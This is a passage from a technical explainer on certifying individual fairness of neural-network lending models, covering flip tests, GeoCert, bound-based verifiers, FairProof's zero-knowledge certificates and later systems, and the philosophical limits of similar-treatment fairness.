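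Yadav and colleagues deal with the difference by fixing the sensitive attribute. With s held at 0, the toy lender has only two inputs left, a and h, and an ordinary robustness algorithm can measure A's distance from the cut-off, which is 0.7. With s held at 1, the distance is 0.4. Each fixed value produces a slice of the input space, and A's fairness radius is the smallest distance across the slices, 0.4. With several sensitive attributes, each combination of values has its own slice, so the method requires each sensitive attribute to have a finite list of values.

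The reduction also makes the problem smaller than verifying fairness for all pairs of people. To check all pairs, a verifier can duplicate the network, give each copy one person's data and check whether the outputs can differ too much. At a single input, the model's output for the applicant is already known, so one copy is enough.

### Walking outward with GeoCert

Yadav and colleagues measure the distance in each slice with GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) introduced in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*. GeoCert finds the exact distance from an input to the nearest point where a ReLU network's label changes.

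Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. If none of them switches, the whole network behaves like a linear formula, just as the toy lender does. The inputs with the same pattern of on and off form a region with flat sides, and these regions together fill the input space. GeoCert starts in the applicant's region and works outward:

1. Compute the distance from the applicant to each side of the current region and add these sides to a list sorted by distance. A side is a place where either a ReLU switches or the label changes.
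2. Take the nearest side off the list.
3. If the label changes there, stop. Its distance is the radius.
4. Otherwise, cross into the region beyond it. If that region is new, add its sides to the list. Then return to step 2.

The small network above shows how the algorithm avoids the problem the gradient search had. We again hold x₁ at 4 and start from x₂ = 0. In the first region, which runs from x₂ = −0.67 to 0.67, both ReLUs are on and y is 0.2. The label doesn't change at either side of this region. Beyond the right-hand side, one ReLU is off and y = 0.6 − 0.6x₂, which reaches 0 at x₂ = 1. The left is a mirror image. After the algorithm has crossed both inner sides, the nearest side left on its list is at distance 1, where the label changes, so the radius in this slice is 1.

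The tester can stop GeoCert early, because the distance to each side it takes off the list is a proved lower bound on the radius. Stopping after the first step in this example would give a certificate of 0.67. If a counterexample from an earlier search shows that the radius is at most, say, 0.8, GeoCert can also skip every side farther away than that.

The exact radius is hard to compute because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The problem is NP-complete if distance means the largest gap in any single feature, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Jordan and colleagues distinguish complete verifiers, which compute the radius exactly but may take exponential time, from incomplete ones, which quickly produce a lower bound that may be far too low. GeoCert is a compromise that starts with a lower bound and raises it until the bound is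 exact or time runs out.

Yadav and colleagues tested their method on networks with two hidden layers and at most ten hidden neurons in total. On average, the algorithm took 13 to 41 sides off its list, depending on the dataset and network. The researchers acknowledge that on very large models this number may be too high for the system to be practical.

Yadav and colleagues also simplify one step so that a customer can check the result cryptographically without seeing the weights. Finding the exact distance to a side requires solving a small optimisation problem, because a side has edges. They instead use the distance to the flat surface formed by extending the side without limit, which requires only basic arithmetic. For example, suppose the applicant is at (0, 0) and a side runs from (3, 1) to (3, 5). The nearest point on the side is its end, (3, 1), which is 3.16 away, but the extended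 line passes through (3, 0), which is only 3 away. This projection distance is never greater than the true one, so the resulting radius may be too small but not too large. For the toy lender, the cut-off in each slice is a complete straight line, so the two distances are equal.

### A missing check in the printed algorithm

The smallest distance across the slices equals the fairness radius only if the applicant passes the flip test, meaning that she would get the same label in every slice. The definition of the radius compares each neighbour's label with the one the real applicant received. Robustness within a slice instead compares each neighbour's label with the one at the centre of that slice, which is the label the applicant would get with s changed to that slice's value.

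Algorithm 1 in the paper, as printed, measures the distance to the boundary in each slice and returns the minimum, but it doesn't compare the labels at the centres. For A and C, this gives the correct radii of 0.4 and 0.7. For B, the distance is 0.2 with s = 0 and 0.1 with s = 1, so the algorithm would return 0.1. This would certify that everyone within 0.1 of B gets the same decision as her, although a person at distance 0 gets the opposite one.

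The more detailed pseudocode in the appendix has the same gap. It includes proofs that the reported number is no larger than the distance in any slice and that the applicant received the model's true label, but neither proof compares her label across the slices. The theorem that the output is a lower bound on the true radius relies on results about a single slice. Under the paper's security definition, a certificate is false if anyone within the certified distance gets a different label, so B's certificate would be false.

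The remedy is to run the flip test first and report no radius if any label differs. This adds one model run per combination of sensitive values, which is very little computation compared with the walk through the regions. The check matters a great deal for applicants like B, because omitting it affects exactly the people whose decision depends directly on the sensitive attribute.

This reading is based on the printed text, and Algorithm 1 is the same in the version that Yadav and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The released code may make the comparison anyway, so a lender that wants to use it should first try it on a case like B, where the right answer is known.

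### Interval bounds

Wicker and colleagues trade exactness for speed. They enclose all the similar people in a box, defined by a range for each feature, and compute bounds that must contain the model's output for everyone in the box. This takes two forward passes, roughly the work of two ordinary predictions. Exact methods such as mixed-integer programming, which researchers mostly use for guarantees over the whole input space, can take exponentially longer.

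Take applicant A with s = 0 and r = 0.1. The box allows a and h to vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and s between 0 and 1. The lowest possible score combines the low ends of a and h with the high end of s, because s has a negative weight:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.26.

The highest combines the opposite ends:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.84.

The width of this interval, 0.58, is an upper bound on the violation, since A's score of 0.7 lies inside it. The exact violation is 0.40, which comes from a neighbour with a = 0.44, h = 0.42, s = 1 and a score of 0.30.

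The interval's width includes both the possible rise above A's score and the possible fall below it, but the violation is only the larger of the two. Measuring from A's score to the farther end of the interval removes most of the excess and gives 0.7 − 0.26 = 0.44. The remaining 0.04 of excess comes from the corners of the box. The corner at a = 0.4, h = 0.4 is 0.14 from A, so a person there isn't within r.

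The same interval also shows that nobody within 0.1 of A can be refused, since its lower end, 0.26, is above the cut-off. But the box grows faster than the set of similar people. The lowest score in the box is 0.4 − 1.4r, which falls below 0 when r exceeds about 0.28, so the method can't certify A beyond that distance even though r* is 0.4. For C, it certifies distances below 0.5, compared with a true radius of 0.7.

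A box fits the set of similar people more closely under some metrics than others. For the Mahalanobis distance with matrix S, the box around that set extends r√((S⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) on either side of feature i. If income and credit history have a correlation of 0.8 and S is the inverse of their covariance matrix, the box is the same as for the straight-line distance, but the set of similar people is 40% smaller. A larger share of the box therefore consists of people who don't count as similar.

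A neural network loosens the bounds in another way, because interval arithmetic treats each neuron separately. Ma and colleagues show this with their small network, letting x₁ range from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Each ReLU can reach 14, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 on the output. But the first ReLU reaches 14 only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = −1, so no input can produce both, and the true minimum is −0.6.

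Symbolic bounds reduce the problem by keeping a formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs. In the example, the first ReLU is at most 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and the second is at most 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2. The x₂ terms cancel when the two bounds are added, so the total is at most 1.4 × 8 + 8.4 = 19.6. The lower bound on the output is then −0.96, which is still too low but much closer to −0.6.

The tightness of the bound can decide whether the tester gets a certificate. Suppose the sensitive feature in the same network ranges only from 0 to 2. The true minimum is 0.2, so everyone in the region gets a yes. Plain intervals can't prove this because their lower bound is −0.6, but the symbolic version can because its lower bound is about 0.09. Ma and colleagues compute their bounds with auto-LiRPA, a software tool they chose for its balance of speed and precision.

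### Faster local verifiers

A modern verifier combines several of these techniques. The tester supplies an input, a region around it and a required label, and the verifier tries to determine whether the model gives that label to every input in the region. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists the three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The verifier proves the label holds by bounding the model's scores across the region. If the lowest possible score for the required label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, every input in the region gets that label.

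When bounds over a whole region are too loose to settle the question, bounds over smaller pieces may settle it. For applicant B at r = 0, treating s as a range from 0 to 1 gives scores between −0.1 and 0.2, which is inconclusive. Splitting the range into the two values s can actually take gives a score of −0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other, which is a counterexample. Real networks may need very many splits.

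*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) names α,β-CROWN as the state-of-the-art verifier. α,β-CROWN belongs to a family of programs that pass provable bounds from neuron to neuron. The paper credits recent work with making verification substantially more scalable, although checking whether a label holds over a region remains NP-hard in general. Both papers use verifiers to explain predictions, but a fairness tester can use the same programs by running one query for each combination of sensitive values. The tester must require the real applicant's label in every query, which also avoids the problem with B in the printed version of FairProof.

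A verifier that checks one distance at a time can still be used to find a radius, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the tester starts with the range 0 to 1 for A. The verifier finds a counterexample at r = 0.5, proofs at 0.25 and 0.375, and counterexamples again at 0.4375 and 0.40625. After these five checks, she knows that r* is between 0.375 and 0.40625. Jordan and colleagues point out that the standard way to do this can't reuse earlier computations, whereas GeoCert keeps improving one bound.

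Inconclusive results are more likely at larger distances. Zhang and Sun note that robustness verifiers give guarantees only for small changes to the ordinary features, and that forcing the distance to be large rarely works in practice. A tester whose metric calls for a large r may therefore get no answer for many applicants. She should report those cases as undecided rather than as passes or failures.

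### Prediction sensitivity

Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, propose a much cheaper approximation. Prediction sensitivity is the size of the slope of the output with respect to the sensitive attribute:

|∂f(x)/∂s|.

Software for training neural networks already computes slopes like this one, so the measure takes only one extra calculation per prediction. For the toy lender, the measure is 0.3 at every input, which equals the change in score from flipping s, but it doesn't show whether the flip changes the decision.

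For a network, the slope can be a very poor estimate of the effect of a flip. Suppose the lender replaces −0.3s with −0.6 × ReLU(s − 0.5). The new term is 0 when s = 0 and −0.3 when s = 1, so every real applicant gets the same score as before, and flipping s still changes the score by 0.3. But the slope now has magnitude 0 for applicants with s = 0 and 0.6 for those with s = 1, because it measures the effect of a slight change in s, which no real applicant can have. The flip test compares the two values that exist and takes only one more run of the model, so there is little reason to rely on the slope for a two-valued attribute. The slope is more useful for an attribute such as age, where a small change is meaningful.

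Maughan and Near acknowledge other limits. The measure isn't an upper bound on the change, can vary greatly with a small change in another feature, and doesn't detect discrimination through proxies. Its scale also varies between models, so a value of 0.1 may be low for one and high for another.

They suggest using the measure to flag predictions that score above some threshold. In a preliminary test, they trained a small network on census data to predict income and discarded predictions that were highly sensitive to gender. The lower they set the threshold, the better the remaining predictions scored on two group metrics. This suggests that the measure detects something relevant, but they didn't check whether flipping gender would have changed the discarded predictions. On average, predictions were more sensitive to relationship status than to any other feature, including gender and race,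 perhaps because it acted as a proxy for gender.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on access to the model. A tester outside the lender can usually run only the flip test and a search, so she can prove that a model is unfair at an input but not that it is fair. A tester with the weights can prove either. The table shows each method's result for applicant A with s = 0.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result for A | How it can mislead |
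|---|---|---|---|
| Flip test | The model's answers | Passes | Misses every neighbour beyond distance 0 |
| Random search | The model's answers | At r = 0.41, 100 neighbours with s = 1 usually reveal nothing | Misses rare counterexamples, especially with many features |
| Gradient search | Gradients, or many queries | Finds a refusal at 0.41, so r* is at most 0.41 | Can get stuck where the slope is zero |
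| GeoCert in each slice, after a flip test | Weights of a ReLU network | r* = 0.4 | Exact if it finishes, but may take exponential time |
| FairProof's algorithm as printed | Weights of a ReLU network | r* is at least 0.4 | May give too small a radius, and gives a false one to applicants who fail the flip test |
| Interval bounds | Weights | v is at most 0.58 at r = 0.1 | Too cautious, increasingly so as r grows |
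| α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers | Weights | r* is between 0.375 and 0.40625 after five distances, if every query is conclusive | May reach no conclusion |
| Prediction sensitivity | Gradients | 0.3 | Can be too high or too low |

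## Giving the affected person a certificate

Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know whether the lender would have approved a person like her. A fairness measure at a single input can be applied to the decision about her, whereas group statistics only describe many decisions together. It also doesn't require a reference dataset, the sample of people on which an auditor usually calculates fairness statistics. The lender can compute the measure after training the model, whatever training method it used.

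Computing a certificate normally requires the model's weights, which lenders keep secret for commercial and privacy reasons. The lender therefore has to compute the certificate itself, and it could invent the number. It could also compute the radius correctly for one model but make its decisions with another, or use different models for different customers. Yadav and colleagues designed FairProof to prevent such cheating without revealing the weights.

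### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To commit to its weights, the lender computes a short string from the weights and a random number, then publishes the string. Others can learn nothing about the weights from the string, and the lender can't feasibly find other weights that produce the same string. Without the random number, someone who suspected that the toy lender's weights were 0.6, 0.8 and −0.3 could compute the string and see whether it matched. Since every customer checks her certificate against the same public string, the lender can't switch models between customers.

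A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. In a standard illustration, a friend wants to convince a colour-blind woman that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and asks him whether she swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the colours were the same, he could only guess, and his chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If he is right every time, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

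FairProof applies the same idea to calculations, and the customer doesn't have to ask any questions. The lender sends her a file, and her computer checks it. The check succeeds if the lender followed the protocol, and has only a negligible chance of succeeding if the lender cheated.

### The protocol

Before accepting applications, the lender publishes the commitment. It also computes and stores one point inside each region of the network (an area in which the same ReLUs are on) and one point on each side of those regions. This can take a long time, but the lender does it only once.

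When a customer applies, the lender computes her label and runs GeoCert, the outward search described earlier, for each combination of sensitive values. Proving facts about every region for every customer would take too long, so the lender deals only with the regions the search visited. It proves five things:

1. The search started in the right region. The lender runs the customer's data through the committed weights to find which ReLUs are on, and derives the region from that pattern.
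2. The distances are correct. If a side lies on the surface a·x = b, its distance from the customer is |b − a·x| divided by the length of a.
3. Each new region borders the previous one. The lender uses the stored point inside the new region to find its pattern of ReLUs. The pattern must differ from the previous one in exactly one place, and the two regions must share the side that the search crossed.
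4. The search stopped at the first visited side where the label changes. At the stored point on that side, the scores for the competing labels must be equal. On every side visited earlier, they must differ.
5. The search visited the sides in the right order. Each side must be at least as close as every other side still on the list.

In the small network from the previous section, with x₁ held at 4, the search crosses the sides at x₂ = −0.67 and x₂ = 0.67, then stops at x₂ = 1. At the starting point, x₂ = 0, both ReLUs receive 4, so the lender can prove that both are on in the first region. Suppose the stored point in the next region on the right is x₂ = 0.8. The ReLUs there receive 8.8 and −0.8, so only the second has switched off and the two regions are neighbours. The lender also proves that the output is 0.2 at x₂ = −0.67 and x₂ = 0.67 and 0 at x₂ = 1, so the label changes only at x₂ =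 1.

Each of these proofs prevents one kind of cheating. For example, if the lender could visit the sides in any order, it could skip a nearby side where the label changes and report a more distant one instead.

The lender then proves that the radius it reports is no larger than the distance it found for any combination of sensitive values. Finally, it proves that the committed weights give the customer the label she received, so that it cannot certify one decision and send her another.

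These proofs show only that the lender ran the algorithm correctly. The printed algorithm is missing the flip test, so applicant B could receive a valid proof of a false radius.

### Time and size

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three standard datasets. Adult covers income and Default Credit covers loan defaults, and gender is the sensitive attribute in both. German Credit covers loan applications, and its sensitive attribute is whether the applicant is a foreign worker. They used the small two-layer networks described earlier, averaged results over 100 random test points, and ran the calculations on an ordinary processor without parallelism.

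The fastest case was German Credit with hidden layers of two and four neurons, where the lender needed about 1.17 minutes to produce a 43.5 KB certificate after receiving an application. With layers of four and two neurons on the same data, the time rose to 4.90 minutes, mainly because the search visited an average of 40 sides instead of 13. The customer can check any of these certificates in seconds.

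The lender can prepare some proofs in advance, because the facts about a region at its stored point don't depend on who applies. In the case where the customer waited 4.90 minutes, the lender had already spent 3.61 minutes on this preparation. Without it, the customer would have waited about 8.5 minutes, or 1.74 times as long. No other case in the tests saved as much. Proving whether the label changes at a side took the most time, because the lender has to do it for every side the search visits and the comparisons take a lot of computation to prove. A wait of a few minutes would be acceptable for a mortgage application but not for a card payment.

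### Limits of the certificate

FairProof works only for tiny networks. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, tried it on a network with 20 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. They had to rewrite the preparation stage because its code was never public. Preparation took 32 minutes. Four of the five certificates they attempted were unfinished after an hour, and the fifth needed more than 512 GB of memory.

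Yadav and colleagues suggest verifying only the final layers of very large models. But the distance would then apply to the network's internal representation of people, so a customer would struggle to tell who counted as similar to her.

The proofs also leak one fact about the model, the number of sides the search visited for each combination of sensitive values. The radii may reveal much more. Suppose the toy lender issues certificates to three applicants whose incomes and credit histories (a, h) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It approves all three whatever their value of s, and each radius equals 0.6a + 0.8h − 0.3, so the radii are 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1. If the applicants compare certificates and guess that the formula is linear, they can solve three equations for the three secret numbers. A neural network is much harder to reconstruct, but a lender that issues thousands of certificates should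 still consider what they reveal together.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine cryptographic schemes for certifying models and found that a provider who knows the audit data can often train a model that passes the audit and behaves badly elsewhere. FairProof avoids this problem because it uses no audit data. Another limit is that the lender issues certificates only once the model is in use, so nobody has any assurance before then. A regulator could ask for certificates for invented applicants before the launch, but this would bring back the reference dataset.

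Finally, the customer has to accept a metric that someone else chose. A valid proof can't show that the metric is a reasonable way to compare people, so a lender whose model discriminates through a proxy can still issue a correct certificate with a large radius. The lender should therefore publish the metric together with the commitment.

### Later systems

PANDA, the system by Zhong and colleagues, is the closest successor. It proves that a model gives the same label to every input within a chosen distance of one person's data. It has handled networks of up to 2.9 million parameters. For the largest ReLU network, each proof took just under 4 minutes to produce and about 10 seconds to check.

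PANDA can handle larger networks because it replaces GeoCert with CROWN, a method that encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. CROWN's running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons, not exponentially. The lender runs CROWN in the ordinary way and then proves only that the results are valid. For example, if a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3, CROWN's upper line runs from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). The lender has to check only these two endpoints, because the graph of a ReLU never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

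On FairProof's largest Adult network, PANDA produced a proof in 35 seconds, compared with 66 for FairProof. But PANDA's proof was 4 MB instead of 19 KB, and checking it took 1.2 seconds instead of 0.02.

PANDA's experiments concern robustness, so a lender would have to adapt it to fairness in the same way as the verifiers described earlier. Like them, it may reach no conclusion. Two further problems affect the current version:

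- The code that Zhong and colleagues tested is not zero-knowledge, so it would not protect the weights. They estimate that adding this protection would increase the proving time only by a small constant factor.
- PANDA rounds numbers to whole multiples of a small unit, and the researchers have not proved that its conclusions remain valid after rounding.

Zhong and colleagues also describe two systems that other teams developed at about the same time. Azkaban accounts for rounding in its guarantee, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce. SecureCROWN hides the customer's data from the lender and the model's weights from the customer. However, it assumes that the lender follows the protocol, so it doesn't help a customer who suspects the lender of cheating.

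Other systems handle larger models by proving group properties. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) moves most of the work to a later audit. The lender answers each customer and records the query and the answer in a form it can't alter. An auditor checks a sample of these records against the committed model and tests whether the groups' outcomes are close enough. The required sample size barely grows with the number of customers, so a million queries require only about 7,600 proofs.

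*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the demographic parity gap without checking individual predictions. It uses the model's weights and two summary statistics for each feature: the difference between the groups' averages, and the largest difference between any person's value and their own group's average. Group measures, like local ones, can therefore avoid a reference dataset, though someone still has to supply the summary statistics.

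| System | Property | Largest model tested | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Individual: a lower bound on the radius at one input | About 130 parameters | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per customer, after preparation |
| PANDA | Individual: the same label within a chosen distance of one input | 2.9 million parameters | Just under 4 minutes per input |
| OATH | Group: similar rates of outcomes or errors | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per query on average, in a later audit |
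| FairZK | Group: an upper limit on the demographic parity gap | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes per model |

OATH adds only 0.23 seconds to the customer's wait, but she cannot learn from OATH or FairZK whether a similar person would have received a different decision. The same is true of *ZK-SR117* (2026), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to the aggregate fair-lending figures that US bank supervisors use. Its demonstration covers two supervisory controls, one type of model and one task.

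*zkLLMPoT* (2026) audits the largest models, which are language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test sequences, and a proof for the largest model takes 131 seconds. The auditor can test fairness, among other objectives, but the proof covers only the model's results on the chosen sequences. FairProof handles much smaller networks, but its guarantee covers everyone similar to the affected person, including people who never applied.

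## What a high or low result shows

A fairness radius is hard to interpret alone because it depends on both how much the model relies on the sensitive attribute and how close the applicant is to the cut-off. An applicant just above the cut-off has a small radius even if the model ignores the sensitive attribute.

### A small radius without discrimination

If the toy lender removes the s term, the score becomes 0.6a + 0.8h. Applicant D has a = −0.05 and h = 0.1, so she scores 0.05 and gets a loan. Flipping s does not change her score, but her fairness radius is only 0.05, because the lender refuses some people just beyond that distance. Under the original formula, which penalises everyone with s = 1, applicant A's radius is eight times as large.

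The radius behaves this way because it counts any nearby change in the label, whichever feature caused it, just as the similar robustness measure does. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) gives one formal definition that covers both fairness and robustness.

A tester can separate the two influences by reporting the distance to the cut-off for each value of s, not just the smallest distance. For D, both distances are 0.05. For A, they are 0.7 with s = 0 and 0.4 with s = 1. The 0.3 difference is due to the sensitive attribute. FairProof already computes these distances, so reporting them would take little extra work, though it would reveal slightly more about the model. In a neural network, equal distances don't prove that the model ignores s, since the nearest points on the cut-off may lie in different directions and happen to be equally far away.

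The radius can also fail to reflect discrimination. Applicant C's radius is 0.7 under the original formula and stays at 0.7 when the lender removes the s term, because the nearest person who gets a loan has s = 0 and the term never affected people with s = 0.

D's small radius does mean that her approval is fragile. If an error lowered her recorded credit history by 0.07, she would lose the loan. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) regard this fragility as a harm in itself when it falls mainly on one group, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

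The choice of model may also matter more for people like D. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines whose predictions differ between models of similar accuracy. On German Credit, when the models had to be almost equally accurate, predictions almost never differed for people with an estimated probability below 0.4 or above 0.6. A looser accuracy requirement widened the affected range to between 0.1 and 0.9. Predictions are also less reliable close to the cut-off. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025) reports that accuracy consistently falls for less robust cases, and suggests using a fairness-constrained model for those cases only. A small radius is therefore a good reason for a human to review the decision, whether or not the model discriminates.

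### A large radius with a wrong decision

Applicant C has the largest radius of the original three, but this guarantees only that the lender would also refuse everyone similar to him. The refusal is still a mistake if he would have repaid the loan.

*Accurate Fairness* (2022) sorts predictions by whether they are correct and whether they stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. It calls a prediction that is wrong but consistent "false fair", which describes C's refusal if he would have repaid. B's refusal is "false biased" if she would have repaid and "true biased" if she would have defaulted. Sorting predictions this way requires knowing the true outcome, and a lender seldom learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

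A lender that refuses everyone and a lender that approves everyone both give every applicant an unlimited radius and a violation of 0. An applicant cannot tell from the radius which of these lenders they are dealing with.

### FairProof's weight-decay experiment

Yadav and colleagues tested whether their certificates could be used to distinguish fair models from unfair ones. They trained networks on their three datasets with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training so that the network learns fewer accidental patterns. They called the models trained without weight decay unfair and those trained with it fair. For each model, they computed the radius at 100 random test points. The "fair" models had larger radii across datasets and network sizes, and the researchers concluded that their method can be used to tell the two kinds apart.

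However, the only difference they established between the "fair" and "unfair" models was the weight-decay setting. They report no separate check of fairness, such as how many of the 100 applicants failed a flip test. Instead, they cite *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* (Islam, Pan and Foulds, 2021) as showing that overfitting makes models less fair and that regularisation (techniques, such as weight decay, that restrain overfitting) makes them fairer.

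Islam and colleagues studied a different kind of regularisation. They trained one type of model with a penalty for unequal predictions between groups, and another against an adversary trained to infer people's sensitive attributes from the predictions. These models were fairer, as expected, but the researchers measured fairness only by comparing groups. In their study of overfitting, they set the L2 penalty to zero. That penalty is equivalent to weight decay under the training method Yadav and colleagues used, so the cited study doesn't directly support the labels "fair" and "unfair".

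Other evidence on weight decay is mixed and also concerns groups. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) found that regularisation settings tended to affect fairness more than other training settings did. It argues that stronger regularisation makes a model depend less on the data, including the sensitive attribute, which narrows the gap between groups. But Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, warn that measures against overfitting can make bias worse. *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021) found this effect in four types of classifier, including a neural network with an L2 penalty. The stronger the regularisation, the more the models underpredicted an outcome for the minority group. The paper attributes this to restricted models concentrating on the majority when they have few minority examples.

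A variant of the toy lender shows how weight decay could increase the radius while the model's reliance on s stays the same:

score = 0.5 + 0.6a + 0.8h − 0.3s.

An applicant with average income and credit history has a radius of 0.2. Suppose weight decay halves the three weights but leaves the constant alone:

score = 0.5 + 0.3a + 0.4h − 0.15s.

The same applicant's radius is now 0.7. But under both formulas, having s = 1 lowers an applicant's score as much as losing half a standard deviation of income. The radius grew because the cut-off moved away from the average applicant, and the lender now approves more people. If weight decay reduced all three weights to zero, the lender would approve everyone and the radius would be infinite.

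The experiment shows that the computed radius differs consistently between models trained in different ways. If the radii are correct, the models with larger radii are fairer at those points, by the definition of local individual fairness. But if any of the 100 applicants fail the flip test, their radii may be wrong, because the printed algorithm would give them a positive radius. The experiment doesn't show that the "fair" models rely less on gender or on whether someone is a foreign worker.

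A more informative experiment would train models with a known amount of discrimination. For example, the researchers could subtract a fixed amount from the scores of people with s = 1 in the training data, vary that amount from one model to the next, and keep weight decay constant. They could then check whether the flip results and the distances for each value of s change with the amount subtracted.

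### Labels and scores

Flipping s changes every applicant's score by 0.3, but it changes the label only if 0.6a + 0.8h is at least 0 and less than 0.3. If income and credit history are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, about 12% of applicants fall in this range. The other 88% pass the flip test, although the lender deducts the same 0.3 from everyone with s = 1.

Which applicants fail the flip test depends on the cut-off. If the lender raises it from 0 to 0.5, B passes because the lender now refuses her either way. A now fails, since her score is 0.7 with s = 0 and 0.4 with s = 1. The change in score is 0.3 at both cut-offs, so measuring it can reveal discrimination that the flip test would detect only at a different cut-off. The change also matters directly if the lender uses the score to set interest rates or credit limits.

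The size of a score change means little unless the scale is known. Doubling every weight in the original formula would double the change from 0.3 to 0.6 without altering any decisions. The tester can make the number easier to understand by converting it into an equivalent change in an ordinary feature. For the toy lender, a score change of 0.3 is equivalent to a change of half a standard deviation in income.

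Recent audits of hiring software similarly distinguish scores from decisions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports the average change in score separately from the flip rate, which it defines as the share of candidates who enter or leave the shortlist. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, also measures scores and decisions separately.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) shows how a single combined measure can fail. An earlier version of the audit calculated the protected features' share of all feature contributions to each decision. This share was worse than chance at identifying decisions that would flip. Its AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a random flipped decision above a random unflipped one, was 0.265, where 0.5 is chance. The size of the score change had an AUC of 0.963 on the same data.

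The toy lender shows why the share can mislead. An applicant with a = 2, h = −1.25 and s = 1 has contributions of 1.2, −1.0 and −0.3. The sensitive attribute accounts for 12% of the total size of these contributions, but it changes the outcome, since the score is −0.1 with it and 0.2 without it. For an applicant with a = −0.1, h = −0.1 and s = 1, the attribute's share is 68%, but the lender would refuse the applicant with or without it.

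The paper rightly concludes that a measure of bias in one decision must account for the distance from the cut-off, but the size of the score change doesn't do this by itself. The change is 0.3 for every applicant to the toy lender, so its size can't distinguish B from A and C. Its high AUC in the hiring data must come from differences between candidates that the toy lender's applicants don't have.

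The tester should therefore report the flip result, the score change and the radius separately:

| Applicant | Lender's formula | Flip test | Score change from flipping s | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | With the s term | Passes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | With the s term | Fails | 0.3 | None |
| C | With the s term | Passes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | Without the s term | Passes | 0 | 0.05 |

D has the smallest radius of the three who pass the flip test, even though her lender is the only one that ignores s. The score change shows that it does. The flip test shows that B is the only one whose decision depends on s, which the score change can't show. Neither measure shows how close D came to being refused.

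### Whether similar treatment is enough

Even a perfect result on all three measures would not show that the lender treats people fairly because, as Fleisher argues, treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. For example, a university admissions system that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded there can reasonably complain that it is unfair.

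His second counterexample is a system that scores people's risk of committing another crime. At first it gives similar people similar scores. Its creators then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar people still get similar scores, but everyone is now rated more dangerous. Any arbitrary change that harms everyone equally produces a counterexample of this kind.

The same change can even improve a local result. Suppose the toy lender subtracts 1 from every score without any justification. B's score is now −0.8 with s = 0 and −1.1 with s = 1, so she passes the flip test and has a radius of 0.8. The lender treats her no better than before, but it now also refuses the people whose approval exposed the discrimination against her.

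The best reply is to stop defining fairness as similar treatment and instead regard similar treatment as a necessary condition for fairness or as evidence of it. Fleisher largely agrees. He says that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition, that clear violations are evidence of unfairness, and that passing the test is evidence of fairness that other findings can override.

The idea of a necessary condition is hard to reconcile with cut-offs. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan's objection that strictly treating like cases alike would forbid sharp limits such as a minimum driving age. Requiring a minimum radius for everyone would also rule out the toy lender's cut-off, because people just above and just below it are nearly identical.

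Requiring everyone to pass the flip test is more plausible, because a lender with a cut-off can meet that requirement by ignoring s. But Fleisher points out that banning any response to sensitive attributes would also rule out affirmative action, which he thinks can be fair. So even a failed flip test is strong evidence of unfairness but doesn't prove it.

The three results differ greatly in strength as evidence. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender uses either the original formula or the one without the s term, but doesn't know which. She tests one random applicant. We again assume that income and credit history are uncorrelated and follow bell curves.

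| Result for the applicant | Probability with the s term | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the flip test | 12% | 0% |
| Passes, with a radius of 0.05 or less | 4% | 4% |
| Passes, with a radius of 0.7 or more | 40% | 48% |

A failed flip test proves that the lender uses the formula with the s term. A tiny radius is no evidence either way, because it is about equally likely under both formulas. A large radius is slight evidence for the formula without the s term. The exact numbers are specific to this lender, but a pass at one input is usually weak evidence about the whole model, since even a discriminatory model can treat most people the same regardless of their value of s.

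### Fairness as a comparison with evidence

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) take a different view of what counts as unfair. They begin with a student who is rejected by one university and later graduates with distinction from a similar one. Her success suggests that the first university made a mistake. Her claim of unfair treatment is more convincing if she can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades and test scores.

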